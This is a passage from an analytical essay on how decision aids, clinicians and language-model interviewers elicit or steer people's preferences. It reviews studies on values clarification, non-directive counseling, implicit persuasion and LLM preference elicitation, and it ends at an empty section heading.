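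Different exercises can lead similar people to state different values. Witteman and colleagues' review includes a trial that comes close to a test for manufactured preferences, in which Pignone and colleagues (2013) studied about 600 men considering prostate cancer screening. Men who did a discrete choice exercise were slightly less likely to name the chance of dying as the most important feature of the decision, while rating and ranking increased the importance men gave to the chance of dying. After the discrete choice exercise, more men also picked an unnamed option that resembled the PSA blood test, but neither exercise changed how many said they intended to be screened.

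An exercise can also push different people in different directions, as it should if it responds to their circumstances. Myers (2003) tested an exercise in which men compared their concerns about prostate cancer screening two at a time. Screening fell overall, but rose among African American men, who have a higher risk of the disease, and fell among white men.

Van Til and colleagues are less optimistic than Witteman and colleagues. Only 13 of the 50 studies in van Til and colleagues' ISPOR review compared groups, and nine of these assigned people at random. By their count, three of the seven studies that compared a numerical exercise with simpler materials found less decisional conflict with the exercise. Eleven studies checked whether people's choices matched their measured preferences, but in different ways, and only two recorded what people intended to choose both before and after the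 exercise. Van Til and colleagues conclude that no method has proved best. Unlike Witteman and colleagues, they found too little evidence to say that more personalized feedback helps people choose in line with their preferences.

The two reviews disagree partly because they used different evidence. Witteman and colleagues pooled randomized trials, many of them about imaginary decisions. Van Til and colleagues left out exercises without numbers, included many small development studies, and considered the results too varied to pool. Neither review shows that exercises do much harm on average, and Witteman's gives fair evidence of a small benefit. But the case for calculating which option best fits a patient's values relies heavily on studies of imaginary decisions, and for a real patient with several concerns, the result depends on how well the list used in the calculation captures them.

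It is hard to tell whether the exercises affect screening choices at all. Crossnohere, Negash and colleagues (2025), in *Values Clarification Methods in Decision Support Tools for Lung Cancer Screening*, reviewed 32 tools for people deciding whether to have their lungs scanned. Thirteen included an exercise, and only one exercise was based on theory. In nine randomized trials, the tools roughly doubled the odds of being screened (odds ratio 1.98, 1.21 to 3.25). If 20 in 100 people would otherwise have a scan, about 33 would after using a tool. Screening increased both with tools that included an exercise and with tools that did nothing to clarify values, so the exercises probably did not cause most of the increase.

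### Whether giving reasons does harm

Values clarification exercises are based on the assumption that examining preferences piece by piece helps people. *Thinking Too Much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) challenged that assumption. Students tasted and rated five strawberry jams, and some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The ratings of students who didn't give reasons agreed fairly well with those of trained tasters (a correlation of 0.55), compared with almost no agreement for students who did (0.11). In a later study by Wilson and colleagues, students who explained their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later than students who hadn't.

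Wilson and Schooler argued that people often don't know why they like something. When asked for reasons, they give ones that sound plausible and are easy to put into words, and then change their opinion to match. The woman with the bad knee might write "long recovery" because it is easy to name and leave out a dread of anesthesia that she can't explain. If she then counts up her list, she may talk herself into an operation she doesn't want. She would believe the preference was her own, since every reason on the list came from her.

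One objection to the jam study is that agreement with trained tasters is a poor test of whether someone knows which jam she likes, though the poster study avoids this problem by asking people how they felt later. A stronger objection to applying these findings to patients is that a patient can't try a knee replacement before choosing it. Her first reaction may come from a neighbor's bad experience or a mistaken idea of the risks, and she needs to think about the facts to correct it. In one of the framing experiments, having to give reasons before choosing protected people from being swayed by the wording of the question. Giving reasons may do the most harm when people already have good direct experience of the options, which patients usually lack.

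The medical evidence is too thin to settle the question. Witteman and colleagues' review includes an experiment by Abhyankar and colleagues (2010), in which 30 healthy women imagined choosing between standard chemotherapy and a trial of a new one. Those who worked through pros and cons used their own values more and felt less uncertain. The exercise did not change which option they preferred, which is mildly reassuring, but 30 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. In the colon cancer experiments, working through pros and cons made people more comfortable with their choices without improving the fit, as might happen if some people were finding reasons for a choice they had already made. Witteman, Julien and their colleagues used only an imaginary decision because they thought some of their strategies might make real decisions worse.

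Exercises that compare whole treatments may avoid the problem, because people can react to each pair without explaining themselves. Yılmaz and colleagues found that their comparisons improved the fit between values and preferences without making people feel any clearer. One explanation they suggest is that people react this way and tend to make up reasons afterwards. No single format is likely to suit everyone, though. People who considered themselves good with numbers felt more conflicted after the comparisons than similar people who did no exercise, while those less confident with numbers felt less conflicted.

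A designer can also leave room for reasons that a patient can't put into words. When a patient's choice doesn't match the sliders, the sciatica tool shows the mismatch with a note that the patient may have other reasons for choosing that option.

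## Clinicians who try not to steer

A clinician, like a chat assistant, can choose each question after hearing the previous answer, which someone writing an exercise in advance cannot do. Some clinicians have tried for decades not to steer people in these conversations, and researchers have recorded consultations to see how well they succeed.

### The rule in genetic counseling

Genetic counselors help people decide, for example, whether to be tested for an inherited disease, or what to do if a fetus has one. Their profession made it a rule to be non-directive, which meant not recommending anything. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* (Eichinger, Elger and colleagues, 2024) traces the rule to the United States at the end of the 1960s and its international spread to the 1980s. Counselors wanted to protect patients' own decisions and to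 distance themselves from paternalistic doctors and early twentieth-century eugenics. German and Swiss law still requires non-directive counseling for prenatal tests, tests related to family planning, and tests that look for a disease before it causes symptoms.

Michie, Bron and colleagues (1997), in *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling*, checked whether counselors followed the rule against steering patients. They transcribed 131 consultations and counted the directive statements. On average, a consultation contained 5.8 statements of advice, 5.8 evaluations and 1.7 statements that reinforced something the patient had said. Counselors and patients did not describe the counseling as uniformly non-directive, and neither did the researchers, who rated it on a scale.

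A count like this shows that the rule did not accurately describe what counselors did, but it doesn't measure how many decisions they influenced. Advising a patient to tell a sister about a result does not push anyone toward a test, and a counselor who gives no advice can still steer by describing one outcome at greater length.

The profession has since argued about whether to keep the rule. *The relationship of nondirectiveness to genetic counseling* (Weil, Ormond and colleagues, 2006) describes a workshop on it at American counselors' 2003 conference. Some newer guidelines no longer use the term "nondirectiveness". Critics say that nobody can suppress every gesture and facial expression, and that any way of stating a risk conveys values. They also point out that genetic tests increasingly guide treatment, where patients expect advice.

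Geneticists don't agree on what the rule means either. Eichinger and colleagues interviewed 20 of them. Some aimed to present the facts with as few value-laden words as possible. One challenged parents who refused a test, to make sure they had thought it through. Others gave their opinion if parents asked, and a few thought it acceptable to steer parents as long as they didn't give orders. One of these said they always "offered" a test, but sometimes "a bit more strongly".

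Parents often ask, "What would you do?" In *‘It’s a nightmare’*, another report on German and Swiss geneticists, some said they never answer this question, and others said they do if the parents seem very helpless. Some instead describe what other parents chose. The geneticist still decides which parents to mention, though this may feel more neutral than giving an opinion. One of the geneticists in Eichinger's interviews stated an opinion at the outset, because most parents would read one into the conversation anyway. This is a good argument for openness, since parents may guess the opinion wrong and can't question it if they have only guessed at it.

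### Steering without a recommendation

Engelhardt, Pieterse and colleagues (2016), in *Use of implicit persuasion in decision making about adjuvant cancer treatment*, studied how doctors steer patients when they may not intend to. They analyzed 105 Dutch consultations with women who had had surgery for early breast cancer. The women could have chemotherapy, hormone-blocking tablets (endocrine therapy) or both, in case undetected cancer remained. These treatments improve a woman's chances by 1 to 15 percentage points and can have more than a dozen common side effects. About half of the women had stage 1 cancer, for which skipping treatment is generally reasonable.

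*Implicit persuasion* means giving cues that one option is right without openly arguing for it. Every consultation contained at least two such behaviors, with a median of five and a maximum of ten, and most of them favored treatment. Engelhardt, Pieterse and Stiggelbout, in *Implicit persuasion in medical decision-making*, describe them in detail:

| What the oncologist did | Example | Share of consultations |
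|---|---|---|
| Named fewer than five side effects | left the rest for a nurse to explain later | 8 in 10 |
| Presented advice as the experts' joint decision | "As a profession we have decided that…" | 8 in 10 |
| Described side effects after the decision | discussed the benefits first, settled on treatment, then turned to the harms | 2 in 3 |
| Stressed the benefits or played down the harms | said several times that most patients get through it without much trouble | 1 in 2 |
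| Gave the patient control of a smaller decision | told her to try the tablets, since she could always stop | 1 in 2 |
| Let one treatment tag along with another | took a yes to chemotherapy as a yes to the tablets too | about 1 in 3 |
| Made the proposal look mild | offered four courses of chemotherapy instead of the usual six | 1 in 5 |
| Commented on the patient's personality | said she seemed like an optimist, and optimists cope better | 1 in 10 |

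Several of these statements are true. Guidelines do recommend chemotherapy for some of these women, and a patient can stop taking the tablets. But saying "you can always stop" skips the question of whether to start. Engelhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff of five side effects is arbitrary, and the study does not show how many women would have chosen differently after a more balanced talk.

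The clearest sign of steering is that some oncologists described the same endocrine therapy tablets in opposite ways. They usually made the treatment sound harmless, just a little tablet every day. But when they seemed keen on chemotherapy, they warned that taking the tablets was a serious matter. The description did not seem to depend on how well the tablets suited the patient, and it varied even between consultations with the same oncologist.

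Much of the steering seems to have come from kindness. Patients said they were frightened, and oncologists reassured them, sometimes making a side effect sound trivial. In one transcript, a woman hears that chemotherapy causes a little nausea and says twice how awful she finds nausea. The oncologist replies that medication can usually reduce it, which is accurate and well meant, but does not ask how much it matters to her.

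Some clinicians do state their advice. In *Decision Making about Localized Esophageal Cancer Treatment*, a study of consultations about cancer of the gullet, about half of the clinicians openly advised chemoradiation followed by surgery. Many did so at the start of the consultation, before anyone had asked the patient what she cared about.

### What a recommendation does to a preference

*The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions* (Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues, 2002) tested whether a recommendation can move people away from what they would otherwise choose. In the study, 102 volunteers considered imaginary medical decisions in which one treatment was obviously better for the patient's health. The doctor recommended that treatment, recommended against it, or said nothing. Recommendations against it led people away from the treatment they chose when the doctor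 said nothing.

They may have reasonably thought that a doctor who advised against the option that looked best might know something the description left out. So we can learn little about a patient's own values from his agreement with a recommendation, because he may be relying on the doctor's.

*Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally* (Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues, 2021) instead used videos in which a doctor described two treatments for cancer, kidney disease or a rheumatic disease. The viewers were 324 patients and 360 other people. In half of the videos, the doctor added that he had had very good experiences with one treatment. Viewers then marked their preference on a scale from 0 (that treatment) to 10 (the other). The average was 5.3 when he expressed no preference and 4.7 when he did.

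The shift is small, and some of it may not be due to steering. The doctor also mentioned a practical advantage of the option he preferred and said patients generally do well on it, so viewers may have been responding to what they took to be facts. The more useful result is that people could not accurately report how the doctor influenced them. How much they said a doctor's preference would sway them did not predict what they preferred. Those who heard his preference felt about as free to take part in the decision as those who didn't, and were about as satisfied and trusting. As with the pre-ticked forms for end-of-life care, asking people whether they were happy with the conversation would not have revealed the doctor's influence.

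Recommendations can also outweigh patients' preferences in real decisions. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* summarizes a study by Scherr and colleagues of men with prostate cancer, in which the physician's recommendation influenced the treatment more than the patient's preference did. The recommendations depended mainly on the man's age and on how his tumor looked under the microscope, not on his attitudes. Age and tumor type are good reasons for medical advice. But if the physician doesn't consider what a man has said about incontinence when giving advice, asking him about it, however fairly, will do little for him.

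### The three-talk model

The physician Glyn Elwyn and colleagues wanted to give clinicians a practical way to share decisions. Their 2012 paper, *Shared Decision Making*, divided the conversation into choice talk, option talk and decision talk. A later version replaced choice talk with *team talk*. *The role of specialty palliative care interdisciplinary team members in acute care* lists what happens in each step, which we can apply to the man with low-risk prostate cancer:

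1. **Team talk.** The doctor tells him that there is a choice to make, offers to help him with it, and asks about his goals.
2. **Option talk.** She compares surveillance, radiation and surgery, and discusses the harms and benefits of each. She might use a written decision aid here.
3. **Decision talk.** She helps him form a preference based on what he has learned, and they make a decision that follows from it.

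The doctor listens and leaves room for deliberation throughout, so she can go back a step. She may need to, because the man might first answer a question about his goals with "get it out of me", before he has heard the survival figures. Elwyn and colleagues stress that exploring what matters most to patients depends on their developing *informed* preferences, so the doctor should ask about his goals again after option talk.

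Telling patients that they have a choice seems to help slightly. In the video experiment by Pieterse and colleagues, viewers rated their room to take part at 5.2 out of 7 when the doctor said that the decision depended on what was important to the patient, and at 5.0 when the doctor didn't. The difference might be larger in ordinary practice, because the doctor mentioned two options in every video, and real doctors often don't.

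Clinicians spend their time unevenly across the steps. *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* classified what people said when patients joined the specialists' meetings about their cancer. Option talk made up 78% of it, decision talk 17% and team talk 5%. The shares needn't be equal, since explaining options takes time, but the professionals also did not explicitly invite the patients to join the conversation. In *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making in Oncology Consultations*, cancer clinicians liked the model but said they don't separate option talk from decision talk. If a doctor merges them, a patient may start to settle on the first treatment before hearing about the others.

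A doctor can follow the model's three steps in order and still steer the patient, for example by naming only two side effects and telling him that he seems like an optimist.

### Motivational interviewing and counseling with neutrality

The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, a way of talking with people who have mixed feelings about changing their behavior, such as smokers who might quit. It is warm and non-confrontational, but *Motivational Interviewing* describes it as goal-driven and directional, because the counselor has a particular outcome in mind. *Motivational Interviewing for Workers with Disabling Musculoskeletal Disorders* names its four processes: *engaging* (building a working relationship), *focusing* (agreeing on what to discuss), *evoking* (drawing out the person's own reasons to change) and *planning*.

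Most of the influence comes from evoking. Suppose a smoker says, "I love a cigarette after dinner, but I hate coughing in front of my kids." The counselor asks him to say more about his kids. *From concepts to treatment* explains that counselors deliberately reinforce *change talk*, the arguments for changing. They treat *sustain talk*, the arguments for staying the same, with respect but do not encourage it. Every reason comes from the smoker, but the counselor chooses which ones he develops. She is steering him, though he may well have come to her because he wanted help quitting.

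The same skills would be out of place if she were helping someone decide whether to donate a kidney. For such decisions, Miller and Rollnick describe *counseling with neutrality*, which goes roughly like this:

1. The counselor decides on purpose not to favor an outcome.
2. She and the client name the options, including doing nothing.
3. She asks about the advantages and disadvantages of each, and gives every side the same curiosity, follow-up questions and time.
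4. She sums up all sides evenly and lets the client decide. She moves on to planning only if the client has chosen.

The evenhanded weighing in step 3, which counselors call a *decisional balance*, can affect how committed people are to change. Miller and Rose (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that weighing pros and cons tends to weaken commitment to change in people who are still undecided, but may strengthen it in people who have already decided to change. *Motivational Interviewing to Improve the Uptake of Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a review with mixed results, similarly suggests that two of its studies may have made participants less willing to be screened by putting more emphasis on exploring their mixed feelings.

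The smoker's wish to quit may have been weaker than it looked, and a fair discussion brought that out. Or the discussion may have created doubts by leading him to come up with reasons to keep smoking that he would not otherwise have considered. The second is a risk whenever a counselor insists on equal time, which keeps the counselor's own preference out of the conversation but still influences the client. If the smoker has one strong reason to quit and one weak reason not to, asking for three of each will add weight to the weak side, much as splitting a concern into two items does in a written exercise.

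How much this matters depends on the decision. For a smoker, weaker commitment probably means worse health. But the man with prostate cancer has no correct treatment to commit to, and if a balanced talk leaves him less sure about surgery, he may simply understand the choice better.

### The case for recommending

In *Physician Recommendations and Patient Autonomy* (1996), the physicians Timothy Quill and Howard Brody argued that doctors had taken neutrality too far. They criticized a model they called "independent choice", in which doctors present the options and the odds but withhold their own experience and advice. In their view, this deprives patients of the doctor's judgment when they most need it and in effect abandons them to the decision. They proposed "enhanced autonomy", in which doctor and patient exchange views openly and discuss their disagreements, and the patient has the final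 say.

The disagreement is partly about what autonomy means. *“Respect for Autonomy” in Genetic Counseling* distinguishes a right to non-interference, which non-directive counseling protects, from a right to the best possible decision-making process. A counselor who only avoids interfering may let a client make a poorly informed or badly reasoned choice. One Swiss geneticist told Eichinger and colleagues that a non-directive approach was "cruel for the patient", and others said many parents find it overwhelming.

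The physician Peter Ubel gives an example in which advice would clearly help. As *In the Literature* (2002) reports, the polio vaccine of the 1970s occasionally caused polio, but a child was ten times as likely to catch the disease naturally. Some parents still refused the vaccine because they did not want to be responsible for their child's suffering. A doctor who recommends the vaccine takes on some of that responsibility and helps the parents get what they already want, a healthy child.

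This example works because nearly all parents share the relevant value. It doesn't apply to low-risk prostate cancer, where the best option depends on the man. Many of the geneticists made a similar distinction. They would press for rapid testing of a critically ill newborn, but several thought that counselors should never direct a decision about ending a pregnancy. But one stopped being neutral precisely when they considered a termination ethically unjustified. Patients are most at risk of being steered when a counselor feels strongly about a question of values.

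Clinicians can compromise by making a recommendation only after the patient has said what matters to him, and basing it on what he said. Pieterse and colleagues think a recommendation fits shared decision-making if it does not come too early and takes the patient's considerations into account. Engelhardt and colleagues also accept open recommendations, ideally informed by the patient's goals. *The perceptions and experiences of community nurses and patients towards shared decision‐making* summarizes a framework by Makoul and Clayman that lists the professional's recommendation after the patient's values and preferences.

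The doctor might tell the man, "You said that leaking urine at work would bother you more than knowing the tumor is there. That's why I'd lean toward surveillance. If the tumor started keeping you awake at night, I'd reconsider." He can object that she misunderstood him, that surveillance doesn't follow from what he said, or that he is already lying awake. If she said only "We advise surveillance," he wouldn't know what reasoning to correct.

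Neither Gurmankin's experiment nor Pieterse's compared early recommendations with late ones, so the case for waiting rests mostly on reasoning. If the man hears the recommendation first, he may report values that support it, and nobody can then tell whether he held them before he heard the advice. Waiting avoids this, but it doesn't correct a biased interview. If the doctor asked mostly about incontinence, her recommendation will reflect her choice of questions, and he will hear it as a conclusion drawn from his values. She can guard against this by asking what they haven't discussed yet, and by writing down which option he leans toward before she gives her advice.

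## Language models that interview people about their preferences

Language models can interview people much as clinicians do. Researchers have mostly tried this on smaller decisions than cancer treatment, such as which articles to read or films to watch. They usually test whether a model has learned anything about a person by having it predict that person's next judgments.

### How GATE works

People normally tell a model what they want by writing instructions or labeling examples, and they have to guess what the model needs to know. Someone who says she likes articles about tennis may mean match reports or advice on her serve, and may not think to say which. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had the model ask instead. They call this generative active task elicitation (GATE) and first released it in 2023. It works as follows:

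1. The researchers give GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and tell it to write the most informative question it can about something not yet covered.
2. The person answers in as much detail as they like.
3. GPT-4 reads the answer and writes the next question. This continues for five minutes.
4. GPT-4 then reads the whole transcript and estimates, for each of a set of new cases, the probability that the person would say yes.

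Li and colleagues tested three kinds of question. Some participants got open-ended questions, such as what hobbies they enjoy and why. Others got yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" The rest judged examples that GPT-4 had invented, such as an article about fusion cuisine. The researchers had also tried unrestricted conversation, but GPT-4 repeated itself or followed the person's latest remark and strayed from the task.

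They describe the goal as making this sum as small as possible:

α × C + β × A

C is the effort the interview requires of the person, and A is the average gap between the person's judgments and the model's predictions. The constants α and β are their weights. The formula represents the person's preferences as a fixed function that the interview has to uncover, so it assumes what Fischhoff calls articulated values. If the questions change the person's preferences, a model that predicts the changed preferences scores as well as one that predicted the original ones.

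### How well the interviews predicted judgments

The experiments had 388 participants in three domains:

| Domain | What the model tried to learn | New cases to judge | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content recommendation | Which online articles the person would like to read | 16 articles | 183 |
| Moral reasoning | When the person thinks it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread | 28 situations | 121 |
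| Email validation | What the person thinks an email address can look like | 54 addresses | 84 |

Each participant used one method. For comparison, some spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. In the first domain, others labeled real news articles, which the researchers picked at random or to cover a range of topics. GPT-4 then made its predictions from the paragraph or the labels.

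The score for each prediction is the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scores 0.8 when the person says yes and 0.2 when they say no. Li and colleagues subtracted GPT-4's score without any information about the person, and measured this gain minute by minute. They then took the area under the curve of gain over time, so a method that gains 0.1 in the first minute and stays there beats one that takes all five minutes to gain 0.1.

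Open-ended questions beat every alternative for articles and email addresses, and did about as well as written paragraphs on the moral question. Their lead was not always statistically significant by the end of the five minutes, so the interviews may mainly have helped GPT-4 learn faster. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

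People left gaps in their paragraphs without realizing it. They rated how well they had covered their preferences about articles on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.3 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterward. For the moral question, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. Bond and colleagues found similar gaps when people listed their objectives for a decision.

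### Considerations people had not thought of

Participants also rated how far the chatbot had raised issues they hadn't considered. The ratings were higher for the tasks about stealing bread and email addresses than for the one about articles. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage of the method.

A model's question can steer the answer. Suppose a woman says that a starving person may steal bread, and the model asks whether it matters that the shop would have thrown the loaf away. She may realize that theft bothers her because of the loss to the baker, which she had never put into words. Or she may have given waste no weight until the question implied that it was relevant. Either way, she would report a new consideration and probably feel that it was her own. Each participant had only one interview, so the experiment cannot show whether the question created such a consideration or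 revealed one the person already held.

A model can also keep a person on one topic. Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Mixtral, an open model. One participant mentioned loving post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether running could build resilience in a post-apocalyptic world. Predictions based on Mixtral's interviews were on average about as good as those based on GPT-4's, so good predictions do not show that an interview was balanced.

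### What the scores can show about influence

Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had influenced people. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph. The shares were similar, so they concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's preferences.

This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 did not push everyone the same way. If its questions had made people more tolerant of theft in general, more of them would have said yes. But GPT-4 asked different people different questions, so any influence could have differed from person to person. Opposite changes would cancel out, as they can in the pooled results on screening. Recording what participants thought before the interview would have revealed such changes, but nobody did this. The groups were also fairly small. On the moral question,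 91 people had an interview and 30 wrote a paragraph, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points on a case that divides people evenly.

The answers used for scoring have a similar limitation, because people gave them after the interview and could look back at the transcript while judging the new cases. The researchers told them not to follow the transcript if it conflicted with their intuition, but could not check whether they complied. The scores therefore show that an interview helps a model predict what someone will say a few minutes later, but not whether the person would have said the same without the interview. A model that had talked someone into a view would predict their answers at least as well as a model that had found out what they already thought.

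This matters more when developers train models to ask questions than when they only instruct them to. A model rewarded for predicting users' later answers could do well by making users more predictable. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that avoids this incentive. The method starts with a finished user profile, generates questions and answers from it, and then deletes the answers one at a time, so that the model learns to ask for what is missing. Because the profile stays fixed, the model gains nothing by changing anyone's mind, but it also can't learn from the profile to recognize a user who is still making up their mind.

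When Li and colleagues used models to simulate the participants, the results were a useful guide to which methods worked best for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral question. Developers who test an interview about values on simulated people may therefore learn little about how it works on real ones.

One simple safeguard is to let people have no preference. The instructions for one questioner in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) require it to support each preference it records with evidence from the conversation, and to omit anything on which the user has no strong preference. This would stop it from recording indifference as a preference, although it would still record a strong preference that its own questions had produced.

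### Dialogues meant to help people form a preference

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, start from research on preference construction and try to help people build their preferences. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo worked out what counts as "respectful" behavior in a computer simulation where four characters each own a quarter of a field and one of them moves around collecting apples and garbage.

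Each participant watched a few varied examples and explained whether the character had been respectful. GPT-3.5 then guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others to consider. The participant responded to both and could revise the earlier explanations, as seven people did. Next, GPT-3.5 asked about an example it could not classify confidently. Finally, the participant labeled 50 new examples, some of which the researchers used to test the predictions.

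GPT-3.5's accuracy, averaged across respectful and disrespectful test examples, was 68% with the full dialogue and 59% with participants' explanations but no reflective dialogue. Guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. GPT-3.5 scored 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it, but a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels scored 79%.

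People defined respect quite differently. One considered only whether the character stayed in its own quarter, while three others each used seven features. But some of these definitions came partly from GPT-3.5. Blair and colleagues report that its guesses and suggestions "actively shaped" the definitions, and that five people reconsidered theirs after seeing the alternatives.

They count this as a success for reflection, and it may be. Someone who had thought only about trespassing could realize that picking up a neighbor's garbage is considerate. But the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the dialogue revealed values people already held or gave them new ones, because both versions had to predict labels that people gave after the dialogue. If GPT-3.5 suggested that collecting garbage is respectful and a participant adopted the idea, the version that had the dialogue would include this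 information and the other might not. It would then predict the participant's labels better in either case. A stronger test would be to give similar people different suggestions and check whether they still arrived at similar definitions.

### Values inferred from a month of chat

An assistant could avoid leading questions about values by not asking about values at all. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people, mostly in their early twenties, text with a chatbot called Day for about a month. Its instructions were to chat like a good friend and bring up new topics; they did not mention values. Each participant sent it an average of 159 messages and filled in a standard questionnaire with 57 statements about 19 values, such as achievement and tradition.

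In a two-hour interview, participants then saw what a model had produced from their chats: a map of the topics they discussed, answers to questions in their voice, and the questionnaire filled in on their behalf, with a reason for each answer. On average, 63.6% of the model's ratings were within one point of the participant's own on the six-point scale. This agreement was modest, since two ratings picked at random would be that close 44% of the time (16 of the 36 possible pairs). When participants compared the two value profiles without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one from their own answers and five preferred the model's. Even so, 13 of the 20 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

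Chats about everyday life can also give a skewed picture of a person's values. Participants pointed out that someone who talks mostly about work will seem to care mostly about work. The model also sometimes assumed that people didn't care about a topic because they hadn't mentioned it. One man had given 5 out of 6 to the statement that it is important for his country to be secure and stable. The model gave it 2, reasoning that he didn't really think about this, although the subject had never come up. After reading the explanation, he agreed with it, saying, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

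Other changes of mind look more like corrections. One woman realized from the model's answers that she had misread some questions about leadership. Another had said she cared a lot about nature, but accepted that the model had a point because she did little to protect it. Since the participants had answered the questionnaire before the interview, the researchers could at least see where an explanation led someone to doubt an earlier answer, which wasn't possible in the GATE experiments. But the man who doubted his answer and the woman who had misread the questions both found the model's reasoning convincing. Researchers therefore can't tell from how convincing people find an explanation whether it corrected them or merely persuaded them.

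Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to deceive or steer them. They worry that people, who can often sense another person's motives, cannot sense the aims behind a chatbot's text. Their warning is about what a company could build; Day had no hidden purpose, and the study did not test whether a system could use someone's values against them. Participants did not believe all of the model's output, and one laughed when it cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he did not care about wealth. Still, some revised how they saw themselves after a fluent explanation, and 17 of the 20 were concerned about companies building profiles of people's values.

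Yun and colleagues suggest making such explanations easier to resist by showing the chat excerpts behind each inference, saying how uncertain it is, and giving reasons for and against it. They also suggest that an assistant ask for the person's own view first.

### How clarifying questions affect what people check

Most assistants that ask about preferences ask only a question or two before they answer. People's tastes in questions vary. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, surveyed 328 people about example conversations with a recommendation system. Respondents tended to favor questions about general features early on, such as what kinds of movies they like, and choices between specific items later. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) found that reactions to being asked varied more between people than between tasks. Adapting questions to each person's tastes could make an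 interview more pleasant, but preference reversals show that the form of a question can change the answer. Two people with the same values might then end up with different profiles because they like different kinds of questions.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at what people do after answering an assistant's questions about their preferences. They gave 180 people imaginary everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each decision came with three firm requirements and left three preferences open. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked about two of the preferences and wrote the answers into its reply. The other half got a reply straight away, with the preferences filled in at random. Each person saw one reply that met every requirement and two that each broke one.

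| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the replies suited people better after the questions. People asked for a different option to suit their tastes in response to 11% of replies, down from 19%. But they also felt less need to double-check the replies, although their general trust in the assistant was about the same as in the other group.

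People were more likely to accept a flawed reply unchanged when the flaw concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it concerned something the assistant had not asked about (43%). In the smart lock task, for example, a user might say that he wants to install the lock himself. The assistant recommends a lock he can install, but it will arrive in two weeks and he needs it within one. Seeing his preference in the reply may make him think this part is settled. Zheng and colleagues cannot say how much of the effect comes from being asked and how much from getting a personalized reply, since the two occurred together.

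The experiment suggests that people may be less likely to catch an assistant's mistakes after it has asked about their preferences. It did not measure whether the questions changed what people wanted. Suppose an assistant asks the man with prostate cancer how he would feel about leaking urine, and then recommends surveillance because of his answer. If patients react as these participants did, he will be less likely to notice that the reply leaves out the higher chance of metastases with surveillance. People may be more careful when their own health is at stake, but the remedy Zheng and colleagues propose would take little effort either way. After answering, the assistant could ask the user to compare the answer with his requirements.

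### Letting people edit what the model has inferred

People can correct an assistant's picture of their preferences only if they can see it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) developed a way to put a model's inferences into plain language. A language model lists reasons why someone might choose each option in a set of examples, then groups them into a few dimensions. For movies, these included emotional depth and humor, and for moral dilemmas, they included privacy and respect for tradition. A statistical model then uses a person's choices to estimate how much they care about each dimension.

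Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing between movies. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, two groups saw three statements about what it implied. One group could keep or remove each statement, and the other could change its level, which for movies ran from "skip" to "love". A third group saw no statements.

The table shows how much people's feedback improved predictions of their other choices, compared with a model that used the same dimensions but ignored the feedback. It also shows how much people preferred the feedback-based summary of their preferences. Positive numbers favor using the feedback.

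| | Gain in accuracy, percentage points | Preference for the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas, keep or remove | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas, change the level | 2.3 | 0.64 |
| Movies, keep or remove | −0.7 (no clear change) | 1.07 |
| Movies, change the level | 2.6 | 1.37 |

In three of the four cases, the feedback gave the model information that the choices alone had not. But when people kept or removed statements about movies, they clearly preferred one summary even though it predicted their choices no better. Like patients' satisfaction with their advance directives, a user's approval of an editable profile is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

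The interface also had features that can steer people in other settings. The model chose the dimensions, much as the author of a decision aid chooses the concerns for patients to rate. It also preselected a level for each statement, which stayed in place unless the person changed it. If someone chooses a drama and then reads that she loves emotional depth, the statement may influence her next choice. The accuracy test used choices from the same session, so it would count a choice influenced in this way as a correct prediction.

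An editable profile is still better than one users never see, because it gives them a specific claim to reject. The assistant could easily remove the default by leaving the scale blank, letting the person rate each dimension, and showing its own guess only afterwards. To test whether the statements influence people, researchers could compare the choices of participants who saw them with the choices of those who did not.

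## A neutral thinking partner that moved people's values

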